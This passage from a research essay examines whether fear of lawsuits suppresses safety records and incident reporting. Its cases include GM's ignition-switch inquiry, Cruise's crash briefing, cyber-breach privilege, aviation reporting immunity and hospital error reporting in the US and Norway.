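His finding about notes links lawyers to missing records most directly. Several employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers "did not want such notes taken," as the World Socialist Web Site (2014) quotes him. This is evidence of what employees believed, but it doesn't show that a lawyer told them not to take notes. Such a habit can spread through a company without an instruction from a lawyer.

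In a 2008 presentation, GM advised employees to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design," according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* The advice made legal sense because a court can admit even an engineer's guess into evidence as the company's own statement.

GM's staff also worried about regulators and made a practice of avoiding words that might attract the attention of the federal car-safety agency, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). The draft of a 2005 service bulletin warned that the cars could "stall," but GM left the word out of the version it sent to dealers and the agency. A dealer's mechanic who searched GM's database for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin, according to another World Socialist Web Site article (2014).

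The same article describes an employee who was reluctant to press safety concerns because he thought his predecessor had lost the job for doing so, a fear that keeping reports out of court would not have addressed.

Much of the delay had causes other than fear. GM's staff generally did not regard a stalled car as a safety problem because they assumed the driver could steer it to the side of the road, according to a passage of Valukas's report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014). They failed to see that the switch also disabled the airbags. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), Senator Dean Heller blamed the delay on GM's failure to understand how it had built its own car, and on an engineer who changed the switch in 2006 without telling anyone or giving it a new part number. Anyone comparing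 older and newer cars would have had no sign that the part was different. GM's safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot, according to Insurance Journal, which looks more like weak investigation than caution.

Ignorance and legal caution are hard to separate here. An engineer who thinks stalls are harmless has no reason to fear a lawsuit over them, but whoever removed "stall" from the bulletin probably knew that a regulator might consider stalls dangerous. The approved vocabulary may also have kept some employees ignorant, because people who read about a "condition" are less likely to ask whether anyone could die.

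GM's lawyers were warned that the company could be liable for punitive damages. Fear of a large verdict should eventually have pushed GM towards a recall, but the lawyers did not act on the warnings. Lower-level lawyers approved a $5 million settlement with one victim, but the general counsel did not know about the lawsuits until January 2014. Senator Claire McCaskill blamed a culture of "lawyering up and whack-a-mole," in which the company tried to limit its liability one lawsuit at a time. On this account, the lawsuits brought information about the defect into GM, but it stayed in the legal department.

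Valukas chaired a law firm that worked for GM, so he was not a neutral investigator. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* quotes GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, as saying that he had found no cover-up and no evidence that anyone had traded safety against cost. The Center for Auto Safety criticised the report as a corporate defence. A finding of incompetence would harm GM less in court than a finding of deceit, which could support punitive damages. The findings about notes and vocabulary are more credible, because they embarrassed both GM and its lawyers.

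### Cruise's account of a robotaxi crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi hit her, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise staff briefed regulators and other officials. According to Cruise's summary, they played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, according to notes by the blogger Dan Luu. Staff still did not explain what the officials had probably missed.

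Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). They concluded that nobody had intended to deceive the regulators (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a failure to understand what the company owed the government and the public (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024).

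That list does not include fear of lawsuits. The lawyers found more evidence of concern about the press than about lawsuits. Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the accident, so they told officials about the other driver and left out the dragging.

Legal caution could still have contributed, because an employee who plays a video without describing it leaves no statement for a lawyer to quote. Quinn Emanuel also had a client to protect. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating (Fortune, 2024), so intent mattered a great deal to Cruise. But silence was a poor legal strategy, because the regulators were likely to see the complete video eventually, and the cover-up allegations exposed Cruise to a possible $1.5 million fine in California. A company mainly worried about its legal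 position would probably have described the dragging at once.

### What inquiries miss

GM's missing notes came to light because people had died, and Cruise's silence came to light because regulators found out what they had not seen. If lawyers at another company discourage notes and nobody gets hurt, no investigator will interview the staff. Nor will anyone investigate a company whose lawyers insisted on an early recall because they feared a jury. The internal documents that become public therefore come mostly from companies where something went badly wrong. They can show that legal caution sometimes suppresses a record, but not how often it does, or how often it has the opposite effect.

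The sample can also make legal caution look rarer than it is. A company that successfully follows legal advice not to take notes leaves little for an inquiry to find, and privilege may keep plaintiffs from obtaining the advice itself. Documents from lawsuits over AI models will have the same gaps.

Interviews can get around part of this problem, because researchers can choose people by their profession instead of waiting for a scandal.

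### Investigations of computer break-ins

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators, and forensic investigators, who work out how intruders got into a network. The researchers contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two insurers' lists of approved lawyers, as well as larger firms and people their interviewees recommended. They did not interview companies' in-house general counsels. One researcher took notes instead of recording, because early conversations showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or unwilling to take part.

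After a break-in, an insurer often sends the company straight to an outside lawyer, who brings in a forensic firm. The firm's findings may be privileged if its job is to help the lawyer give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, but probably not if its job is to repair the company's security. Lawyers therefore try to make the investigation look as much like legal work as possible, and many avoid creating documents that a court might order the company to hand over.

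All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage a written final report, and about half normally told the forensic firm not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups." When lawyers allowed a report, they edited it closely. One lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator described arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to calling a server "vulnerable."

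Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the company had taken good precautions. Several said they would probably not want one if the company's security had been very poor, it had responded negligently, or a lawsuit was likely. The break-ins that people could learn the most from are therefore among the least likely to be explained in writing.

The best evidence of motive is that lawyers changed their practice after a court ruling. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report that it had tried to keep privileged. One lawyer said that about 75% of their cases had produced written reports before the ruling, and that more than 75% did not afterwards. These figures are recollections, not counts of case files. Another lawyer had told investigators not to write reports and had received none since the ruling. This is much stronger evidence than a doctor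 ticking "fear of litigation" on a questionnaire, because the lawyers were explaining their own decisions and could name the ruling that had changed their minds.

Lawyers protected privilege in other ways too, some of which interfered with the investigation itself.

| What lawyers did | Why it helps in court | Costs that interviewees described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hired a forensic firm that was new to the company | The firm appears to be working on the legal case, not routine security | Investigators had to learn the network during the emergency |
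| Joined calls and emails about important findings | The lawyer appears to be directing the work | Requests took longer, and short-lived evidence could disappear |
| Shared findings with only a few decision-makers | The findings look like legal advice | Staff who knew the systems best had to leave calls early |
| Kept recommendations out of the report | A plaintiff cannot ask why the company ignored them | Technical staff had no document to support a request for money |
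| Answered insurers' questions only by phone | The company is less likely to lose the privilege | Insurers learned too little to judge risks better |

Many lawyers thought spoken recommendations were good enough, but investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses over the phone, and that the person who hears the advice may soon leave the company.

How far companies cooperated with regulators depended on how much power the regulators had. One law firm never gave them documents and answered their questions only orally. Many lawyers saw little point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which they thought was either too short of staff to prosecute or determined to punish companies whatever the companies did. But one lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission because his clients would have to deal with it again. A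 state insurance regulator usually got what it wanted from the companies it supervised because it could threaten to revoke their licences. Companies may thus disclose information, as well as withhold it, because they fear legal consequences.

State laws also require companies to disclose some break-ins, though not in much detail. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many break-ins go unreported. It shows how a company can disclose a break-in without properly explaining it to regulators, insurers or its own staff.

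Companies seemed less cautious before a break-in, even though privilege rarely covers routine security tests. Most interviewees thought that firms carried out these tests anyway, because preventing an attack mattered far more than avoiding an awkward document. This fits what the judges in the cruise-ship case predicted, that lawsuits would discourage accident investigations more than routine safety reviews. However, lawyers toned down some of the results. One lawyer told the investigators to leave an alarming assessment as a draft.

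Money may explain some of this behaviour. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that emphasising confidentiality helps lawyers stay in charge of the response. Some of the firms handle thousands of break-ins a year, and lawyers elsewhere called their approach "cookie cutter." Investigators also have reasons to exaggerate the harm, since a list of recommendations can bring them more work. Several lawyers dismissed such lists as marketing. But not every lawyer thought silence was safer, and one said a judge would see the lack of a report or recommendations as a transparent attempt to hide information from plaintiffs.

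The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common each practice is. *Lessons Lost*, a companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, added an online workshop to check the findings, but it is not independent confirmation because it used the same number of expert interviews by largely the same team.

### Hospitals that became more open

In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) reached a much more optimistic conclusion about hospitals. Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, interviewed 35 people, nearly all of them hospital staff who managed legal risk or patient safety. She also sent a survey to more than 5,000 members of a national association of risk managers and received 413 usable responses, about 8%.

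Her interviewees agreed that hospitals used to be secretive. One recalled that when risk managers first arrived in the 1970s, they told staff, "Don't talk." At the University of Michigan's hospitals, lawyers were still telling staff to "shut up" after an error until 2001 or 2002. By the time of the study, risk managers were urging doctors to tell patients what had gone wrong, even if they might then call a lawyer. Of the 293 people who answered a question about apologies, 81% said their hospital had a policy of apologising for substandard care.

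Hospitals had several reasons to change. The main accreditation body began requiring them to disclose bad outcomes to patients in 2001, and many risk managers had come to believe that honesty leads to fewer lawsuits. Some also argued that a patient who sues will learn the facts in discovery anyway. Rules that keep apologies out of court seemed to have little effect on whether hospitals had an apology policy. In states with such rules, 84% of hospitals had one, compared with 80% elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 35 of the hospitals were in states without such rules, and the comparison combined states that protect admissions of fault with those that protect only expressions of sympathy.

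Hospitals also learned from lawsuits about errors that their staff had not reported. When a claim arrives, a risk manager first checks whether the hospital already knew about the event. If it did not, the manager may look into whether someone failed to follow the reporting procedure. In the survey, 86% of respondents said their hospital often or sometimes used new claims to look for safety lessons, and 81% said the same of material from discovery. Fewer than 5% said their hospital rarely or never used information from lawsuits this way.

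The best-known example comes from anaesthesia, where the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying closed malpractice claims in 1983 to find out what had gone wrong. According to Schwartz, about ten years later the error rate had fallen from between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000 anaesthetics to one in 200,000. Anaesthetists also adopted better monitoring equipment in those years, so the study does not account for all of the improvement, but researchers could not have done the study without records of lawsuits.

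The low response rate is a weakness. Schwartz acknowledges that risk managers who think lawsuits harm safety may have been less likely to respond, though she had no evidence of this. Large hospitals were also heavily overrepresented.

A more serious limitation is that she questioned managers, not the doctors and nurses who decide whether to report an error. Staff can be afraid to report errors even when the hospital has a good policy. The first federal inspection found a very large reporting gap in October 2008, when risk managers were already describing a change in attitudes. Greater openness among managers had evidently not closed the gap, whatever its cause.

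### Why hospitals and technology companies differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Schwartz found that hospitals talked more freely about errors where the law protected those conversations. Every state protects doctors' peer reviews to some degree, and at least 21 protected error reports from discovery at the time of her study. A company investigating a break-in, by contrast, has to rely on rules that the legal profession wrote for lawyers and their clients, and cannot be sure a court will apply them.

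One of her examples comes close to a controlled comparison. South Carolina protected reviews of doctors by other doctors, but not reviews of nurses by other nurses. A small hospital there held no nurse reviews, even though its risk manager thought they could be very useful. The doctors and nurses worked in the same building for the same managers, so the difference in protection is a plausible explanation. But this is only one hospital, and it may have given nurse reviews a lower priority for other reasons.

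Other hospitals, like the lawyers who handle break-ins, tried to keep information about incidents from plaintiffs. One asked staff to write any additional comments about an incident on a separate sheet that plaintiffs could not obtain. Two used to limit internal discussion of open lawsuits because a plaintiff might be able to demand a record of it. They became more open, or expected to, after qualifying as Patient Safety Organizations, whose safety discussions federal law protects. At one of them, managers had previously changed a procedure because of a lawsuit without telling staff why.

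Hospitals also differ in ways other than legal protection. Accreditation rules require them to investigate serious unexpected injuries, so a manager cannot skip an analysis because it seems too risky. A hospital also has more reason to learn from each error, since it will treat similar patients the next day and will probably face similar claims. The lawyer who handles a break-in may move on to another client within weeks, and no one will blame that lawyer if another intruder uses the same weakness two years later.

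The choice of interviewees probably widened the contrast. At 12 of the 25 hospitals in Schwartz's interviews, one person or department handled both legal risk and patient safety. Schwarcz and colleagues spoke to outside lawyers whose main job was to limit legal risk. If they had interviewed more security managers inside companies, they might have heard about more efforts to learn from break-ins. If Schwartz had interviewed the lawyers who defend hospitals in court, she might have heard more about what staff should not write down.

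GM had more in common with the companies that suffer break-ins than with a hospital. It had no equivalent of peer-review privilege, and its safety staff avoided taking notes and using alarming words. But GM also differed from a hospital in its products, regulator and management, any of which could have affected what employees wrote. To isolate the effect of legal protection, researchers need cases in which the law changed while the workplace stayed much the same.

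## Reporting before and after legal protection changed

When a legislature changes how the law treats incident reports, the same pilots or nurses keep working in the same place for the same managers. If they then file many more or many fewer reports, the law is a plausible cause. Such a change is a natural experiment, which researchers did not arrange but can use to estimate an effect. Comparing the number of reports before and after the change gives stronger evidence than a survey because it measures what people did and doesn't depend on them describing their motives honestly.

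These comparisons are weakened because other things usually change along with the law. A government that starts to protect reports may also make them compulsory, or introduce a new form and send officials to explain it. If it acts just when reporting has slumped, some of the recovery would have come anyway. New equipment can also affect the count. According to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*, US reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in the year to September 2012. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had begun to accept reports from staff without punishing them, but some of its facilities had also begun to detect these events automatically. The totals do not show how much each change contributed.

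It also matters whether the law protects people from punishment, from dismissal or from lawsuits. Most of the cases with usable counts come from aviation, where the protection was against punishment.

### Immunity for American pilots

In the 1950s some US airlines asked their pilots for anonymous reports of near-collisions. Brown's *FAA History Lesson -- February 23* (2008), which quotes the FAA's official chronology, attributes the failure of these schemes to pilots' fear of federal discipline. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal regulator, then promised not to punish pilots based on their own reports, although it could still act on information from other sources. According to the FAA, the Board ended the programme after about three years, saying that new reports only repeated what it already knew.

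The FAA again offered immunity from January 1968, only for reports of near-collisions, and withdrew it in the early 1970s. Comparing the number of reports each year, from before the offer to after its withdrawal, would be a good test of immunity's effect. The FAA probably collected these counts, since its *Near midair collision report of 1968* (1969) runs to almost 200 pages. Without them, any estimate of the effect's size is only an impression. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA concluded that pilots' willingness to report depended significantly on whether it could keep them anonymous.

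In May 1975 the FAA extended the offer to reports of any unsafe condition. Pilots and controllers who reported promptly would escape discipline, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct (*FAA History Lesson -- April 8*, 2008). After six months the programme had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union objected to sending reports to the agency that could punish its members. Aviation groups also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in its earlier study of near-collisions.

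In April 1976 the FAA therefore turned the collection of reports over to NASA, which could not take away a pilot's licence. NASA aimed to remove the reporter's identity within 72 hours. If anyone involved in an incident reported it within five days, the FAA waived discipline against everyone involved. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, but more than 5,000 arrived.

Both schemes offered immunity, so immunity alone cannot explain why the first received no reports and NASA's received thousands. By the time of NASA's scheme, the recipient had changed, the database no longer named airlines or aircraft models, and the main aviation organisations had agreed to recommend the scheme to their members. Pilots apparently needed a reason to believe the promise of immunity. Immunity may still have been necessary, since NASA's scheme offered it from the start.

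Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver in 1979. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. For those pilots, the waiver was a reward for reporting as well as a protection against being harmed by a report. Some of the 5,000 reports a year therefore reflect demand for the waiver, which is somewhat different from the removal of a fear that had kept people silent.

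Other figures from the dispute suggest that most reporters had little to fear. According to a study that Eisenbraun cites, only about 3% of the reports, or roughly 165 a year, concerned matters on which the FAA might have taken enforcement action. But pilots cannot always tell whether they have broken a rule, and Eisenbraun thought that people in doubt might stop reporting if the waiver disappeared. The FAA compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who filed the report, and it could still record a violation as long as it imposed no penalty. According to Dyer, a pilot can use this protection only once every five years.

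The waiver did not protect anyone from a lawsuit. NASA forwarded reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA with the reporter's name attached, so reports of the events most likely to lead to claims had no protection. An airline could still discipline a pilot, although anonymity made it harder to learn who had written a report.

### Denmark's fall and recovery

In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to disclose the contents of its incident reports. It received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to a presentation for the authority (Christensen, 2007). This is better evidence of how exposure affects reporting than most of the American history, because the authority had not introduced a new form or a new duty to report. But prosecutors, employers, plaintiffs and journalists can all read a public report, and the fall doesn't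 show which of them worried the people who stopped reporting.

Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. It made failure to report illegal, barred the authorities from disclosing reports, and ruled out prosecuting people on the basis of reports they had filed. Denmark described the results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Over the first two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 24% of which concerned air traffic control. Many of the air traffic control reports described a type of event that nobody had previously reported to the authority.

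The increase may have done little more than reverse the fall in 1997. If reporting had stayed at half its 1996 level until the new law and then risen by 75%, it would have reached only about 88% of the 1996 number. The actual rise was somewhat larger than 75%, and the two sets of figures may not cover the same reports, so reporting could have recovered fully.

These totals also don't show how much of the increase came from confidentiality and how much from making reports mandatory. A controller who files a report because failing to do so is now an offence may still be afraid. Air traffic control also got its own reporting form, which could have raised the count by itself. The law mainly protected against prosecution and publicity. Confidentiality would also make a report harder for a plaintiff to obtain, but Denmark's paper describes the problem as prosecution and release to the press, and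 does not mention lawsuits.

### Dutch controllers in court

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots spotted a Boeing 747 and had to stop. Prosecutors later charged air traffic controllers over the incident. *Flight International* and SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, reported three controllers, while the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) refers to two employees whom the court convicted but did not punish.

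Controllers submitted half as many incident reports over the years of the legal proceedings, according to *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*. The article does not give the number of reports. If the counts were small, such as a fall from 40 reports to 20, the drop could be due to chance. The timing is also uncertain, since SKYbrary places the drop after the convictions in 2002. The controllers' employer had reason to emphasise the harm, because it was angry about the prosecution and thought it should have been prosecuted instead of its staff.

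Still, a drop that large would be striking given such a lenient outcome. If it began before the verdict, controllers were reacting to the prospect of a police investigation and a trial rather than to the sentence, so a promise of light penalties would not have reassured them much. The Dutch later added legal protection when they put European rules on incident reporting into national law, but SKYbrary's account does not show how much reporting recovered.

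Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, looked for the same effect more widely, mainly through 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires. He had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining the air traffic control agency. He found that more forceful prosecution was associated with less willingness to report in some fields. European law had meanwhile made reporting mandatory, which makes the change harder to interpret.

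One of his interviews suggests why a single prosecution might have such a large effect. A 28-year-old pilot told him that she would answer the police honestly after a fatal collision. She was appalled when he explained that her answers could lead to her arrest for involuntary manslaughter, which she had never realised. More generally, he found that pilots and controllers tended to talk freely to the authorities, and even incriminate themselves, without first asking a lawyer. People like this have little fear of legal consequences until they hear about a case in the news, so a survey done before then would underestimate how much a prosecution could reduce reporting.

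Dekker and Laursen conclude from cases like these that reports increase greatly when a system becomes confidential and fall when a court threatens to expose the people who contributed. They attribute the reluctance to report to fear of retribution from superiors, others at work or an outside agency. This explanation fits the aviation record well, but it concerns punishment at work or by the state. An injured passenger usually sues the airline, so a pilot who welcomed immunity from the FAA may have given little thought to lawsuits.

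### Hospitals, where the counts are poor

The US Patient Safety Act of 2005, which protects what hospitals share with Patient Safety Organizations, bears more directly on lawsuits. It also forbids hospitals from retaliating against employees who report to these organizations in good faith, which offers some protection against job loss. It does not protect a careless nurse from discipline for the care she provided.

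The two federal reviews of hospital records described earlier happen to cover periods before and after the law's regulations took effect. On a rough comparison, the share of harm events that hospitals captured without searching records rose only from 14% to 16%. If fear of discovery had been suppressing a large share of reports, one would expect a larger increase after a decade of federal protection.

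This is a weak test, though. Hospitals can choose whether to work with a Patient Safety Organization, many states already protected hospitals' reports, and the law won't reassure nurses who don't know about it. A better study would compare the number of staff reports at hospitals that joined early and at similar hospitals that joined late.

Florida moved in the opposite direction. In 2004 its voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, including records that state law had kept confidential. The amendment exposed hospitals' reports to people who might sue, but it did not make regulators or employers any harsher. It could therefore be the best natural experiment on fear of lawsuits, with hospitals in neighbouring states as a comparison. But nobody seems to have published a count of Florida's incident reports before and after the vote.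 Even a good count would be hard to interpret for later years, because Congress passed the Patient Safety Act in 2005 and gave hospitals a competing claim to confidentiality.

Two prosecutions alarmed nurses and doctors much as the Schiphol case had alarmed controllers. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, of criminally negligent homicide after she gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. She had admitted the mistake at once, and she lost her job and licence. In Britain, a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015 over the death of a six-year-old boy. The High Court struck her off the medical register in 2018, but the Court of Appeal later reversed this.

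Many clinicians predicted that colleagues would stop reporting errors, but there seems to be no reliable count for either case that shows whether they did. Staff shortages after the pandemic would also have affected hospital reporting around 2022. A drop in reporting after either case would be evidence that clinicians feared prison, dismissal or the loss of a licence. It would be little evidence about the effect of civil suits, which American doctors had faced for decades before the Vaught case.

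### The lapse of a cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which expired on 30 September 2025, protected companies that shared signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that intruders use, with each other or with the government. According to Inside Privacy, it limited their liability for sharing, exempted the information from public-records requests and let companies share it without losing legal privilege. It also shielded them from antitrust law. The Act protected companies from legal claims but did not protect their staff from punishment or dismissal.

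The Cipher Brief (2025) reported a warning that sharing between companies and the government could fall by as much as 80%. A few weeks later, CyberScoop's *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* reported that sharing through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. Michael Centrella, who wrote the article and was arguing for renewal, is head of public policy at SecurityScorecard, a security company. He attributed the figure to preliminary data from industry groups and federal partners but did not name them or give the totals.

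Other accounts describe a delay in sharing more than a collapse. Two weeks into the lapse, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) found that companies were consulting their lawyers before sharing information they had previously sent without asking. They worried about exposing flaws in their security or possible fault for an attack. Two security companies, CrowdStrike and Halcyon, promised to carry on as before. In NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, the electricity industry's sharing centre, a private body, described its work as "business as usual". None of these sources gives figures for how much information was shared.

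The federal government shut down just as the law expired, so sharing with federal agencies could have fallen even if no company had feared lawsuits. Some companies may also have expected Congress to protect them retroactively, as a bill introduced during the lapse would have done, and that expectation would have weakened the deterrent.

Legal protection also had not kept companies in the government's automated sharing programme. Its participants outside the federal government fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 by late 2022, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes renewing the law. The law was in force throughout. In September 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the agency in charge still had no final plan for the programme's future (DHS OIG, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, 2025). A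 company might reasonably leave a service that seemed neglected, regardless of the legal risk.

The same department removed a different protection in March 2025, when it closed a forum in which companies could discuss weaknesses in critical infrastructure without public-records exposure or antitrust risk. According to Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group and cancelled a meeting, because they no longer knew what they could safely share. This is only one industry, but its leaders withheld specific findings as a direct result of losing the protection.

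Congress restored the 2015 law on 12 November 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but it lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026 (CNAS, *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, 2026). By October, Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, had not seen "too much change" in sharing, he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That effect would not show up in a count of existing members' contributions.

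The protections now run until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew them through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). As long as the law depends on stopgap funding bills, any new lapse will probably coincide with another government shutdown, and researchers will again struggle to tell whether a drop in reporting is due to companies' fear of lawsuits or to the closure of federal offices.

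## Places with strong and weak liability compared

If fear of lawsuits is the main reason hospital staff don't report harm, they should report a much larger share of it where patients rarely sue or where the law protects reports well. American hospital staff reported about 14% of harm events in the 2012 federal study. If fear of lawsuits had caused even half of the missing reports, staff at a similar hospital without that fear would have reported about 57%.

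### American states with stronger and weaker privilege

*State Medical Peer Review* (Scheutzow, 1999) compared American states by how well their laws protected doctors' peer reviews. Scheutzow measured reporting by counting the disciplinary actions that hospitals sent to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that hospitals check before they let a doctor practise. A hospital must report to it if it restricts a doctor's right to practise for more than 30 days because of incompetence or misconduct, or if the doctor resigns during an investigation.

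*Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016) found that stronger privilege did not lead to more reports, and that the only law that made a difference was a strong penalty for failing to report. According to a summary of the study by the consumer group Public Citizen, hospitals in states with such a penalty were 40% more likely to have reported at least one action over five years than hospitals in states with none. The absolute effect was small, since a hundred typical city hospitals would have filed only eleven more reports in five years.

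The study is a weak test of privilege because nearly every state had one. Scheutzow classed only New Jersey, Oklahoma and West Virginia as having none, and West Virginia had a privilege on paper that the doctor under review could waive. Among the other states, she treated a privilege as weaker if, for example, it let licensing boards see the records. That exception matters to a doctor who fears losing his licence, but it does little to help a patient's lawyer get the records. Patients therefore had trouble getting the records in most of the states the study compared, including those with weaker privileges.

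The finding about penalties has a similar problem. Only California, New Jersey and West Virginia could fine a hospital $5,000 or more, and New Jersey and West Virginia are also among the few states without privilege. Hospitals in the three states may have reported more because of the fines, or for some reason connected with the lack of privilege. California has far more hospitals than the other two and may account for the result. Still, if exposure to lawsuits strongly suppressed reports, it would be surprising to find New Jersey and West Virginia in the group that reported more.

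Public Citizen reports two explanations that Scheutzow offered for the effect of penalties. Hospitals may discipline doctors but not report it unless they face a penalty for staying silent. Or, where the rule is ambiguous, they may assume it doesn't apply to them, and read it more strictly once a mistake could cost them money.

### Why discipline is a poor stand-in for incident reports

Before a hospital reports a doctor to the data bank, somebody must report an incident or complain about the doctor, a committee must review the case, and the hospital must impose a penalty long enough to count. Privilege could therefore lead many more nurses to report incidents without changing how often hospitals suspend doctors. Scheutzow acknowledged that the best peer review might catch and correct a doctor's difficulties early, so that the hospital would never need to take formal action. She still assumed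 that more peer review would produce more data bank reports, because hospitals were reporting so few.

The lawsuits people fear also differ. A hospital that suspends a surgeon may worry most about a suit from the surgeon, who could lose his livelihood. Congress was responding to suits of this kind when it gave peer reviewers immunity from damages in 1986. A nurse who records a medication error, if she fears a lawsuit at all, fears one from the patient.

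Hospitals can also avoid reporting to the data bank without hiding anything from their own staff. In a 1994 survey of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, cited by Public Citizen, a fifth said they had used measures they did not have to report more often since the data bank opened. Some required extra training instead of restricting a doctor's work, and 5% increased their use of suspensions shorter than 31 days. A state medical board member told Public Citizen that hospitals were giving doctors leaves of absence instead of suspensions. These hospitals had identified a problem and acted on it, but in Scheutzow's data they would look the same as hospitals that had done nothing.

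Benson and colleagues think that privilege makes underreporting worse, because it prevents regulators from checking what hospitals leave out. By the end of 2007, 49% of registered hospitals had reported no actions to the data bank in more than 17 years. In 2002 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tried to measure hospitals' compliance and offered them amnesty for any violations it found. The hospitals refused to open their peer-review records, and the firm abandoned the study. Benson and colleagues take this as a sign that secrecy protects underreporting, though they admit this is hard to prove. The refusal also fits the opposite view. A hospital afraid of lawsuits had good reason to decline, because a government amnesty would not necessarily stop a patient's lawyer from requesting the same records.

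A law could use the fear of lawsuits to increase reporting. In *State Peer Review Laws as a Tool To Incentivize Reporting*, Sawicki proposes that states link the peer review privilege to the duty to report doctors' misconduct. If hospitals lost the privilege when they failed to report, the ones most afraid of lawsuits would have the most reason to comply. Federal law already lets the government withdraw a hospital's immunity for persistent failure to report, but according to Benson and colleagues, it has never done so.

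### Countries with no-fault compensation

Norway is a better test because its compensation system lowers the risk of a lawsuit itself. Injured patients apply to a national no-fault scheme, which pays them without requiring proof that anyone was to blame, so they have much less reason to sue. The law also requires hospitals to report serious events, and since 2012 most of these reports have gone to a health directorate that cannot punish anyone for them.

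Johansen, Braut and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse events reporting by obstetric units in Norway*, checked how many events twelve maternity units reported in 2014. They used the national birth registry to find serious events in which a baby died or was in poor condition after a lack of oxygen, a baby was hurt or needed intensive care because a shoulder got stuck, or a mother lost a great deal of blood. They then asked each unit for the patients' records and any internal reports.

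| Group of events | Events | Reported inside the hospital | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All events | 524 | 49 | 9% |
| Lack of oxygen | 103 | 27 | 26% |
| Stuck shoulder | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Severe bleeding | 361 | 17 | 5% |
| Very serious events of any kind | 149 | 29 | 19% |
| Small units | 72 | 7 | 10% |
| Medium-sized units | 188 | 28 | 15% |
| Large units | 264 | 14 | 5% |

The units reported even fewer events, 39, to the national authorities. Nearly half of the 49 internal reports lacked a proper assessment or any proposal for improvement. Six of the twelve units were in the study because the supervisory board already suspected that their care was risky, and the board picked the other six at random. The randomly picked units reported about 10% of their events, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance, so the selection of risky units doesn't explain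 the low figures.

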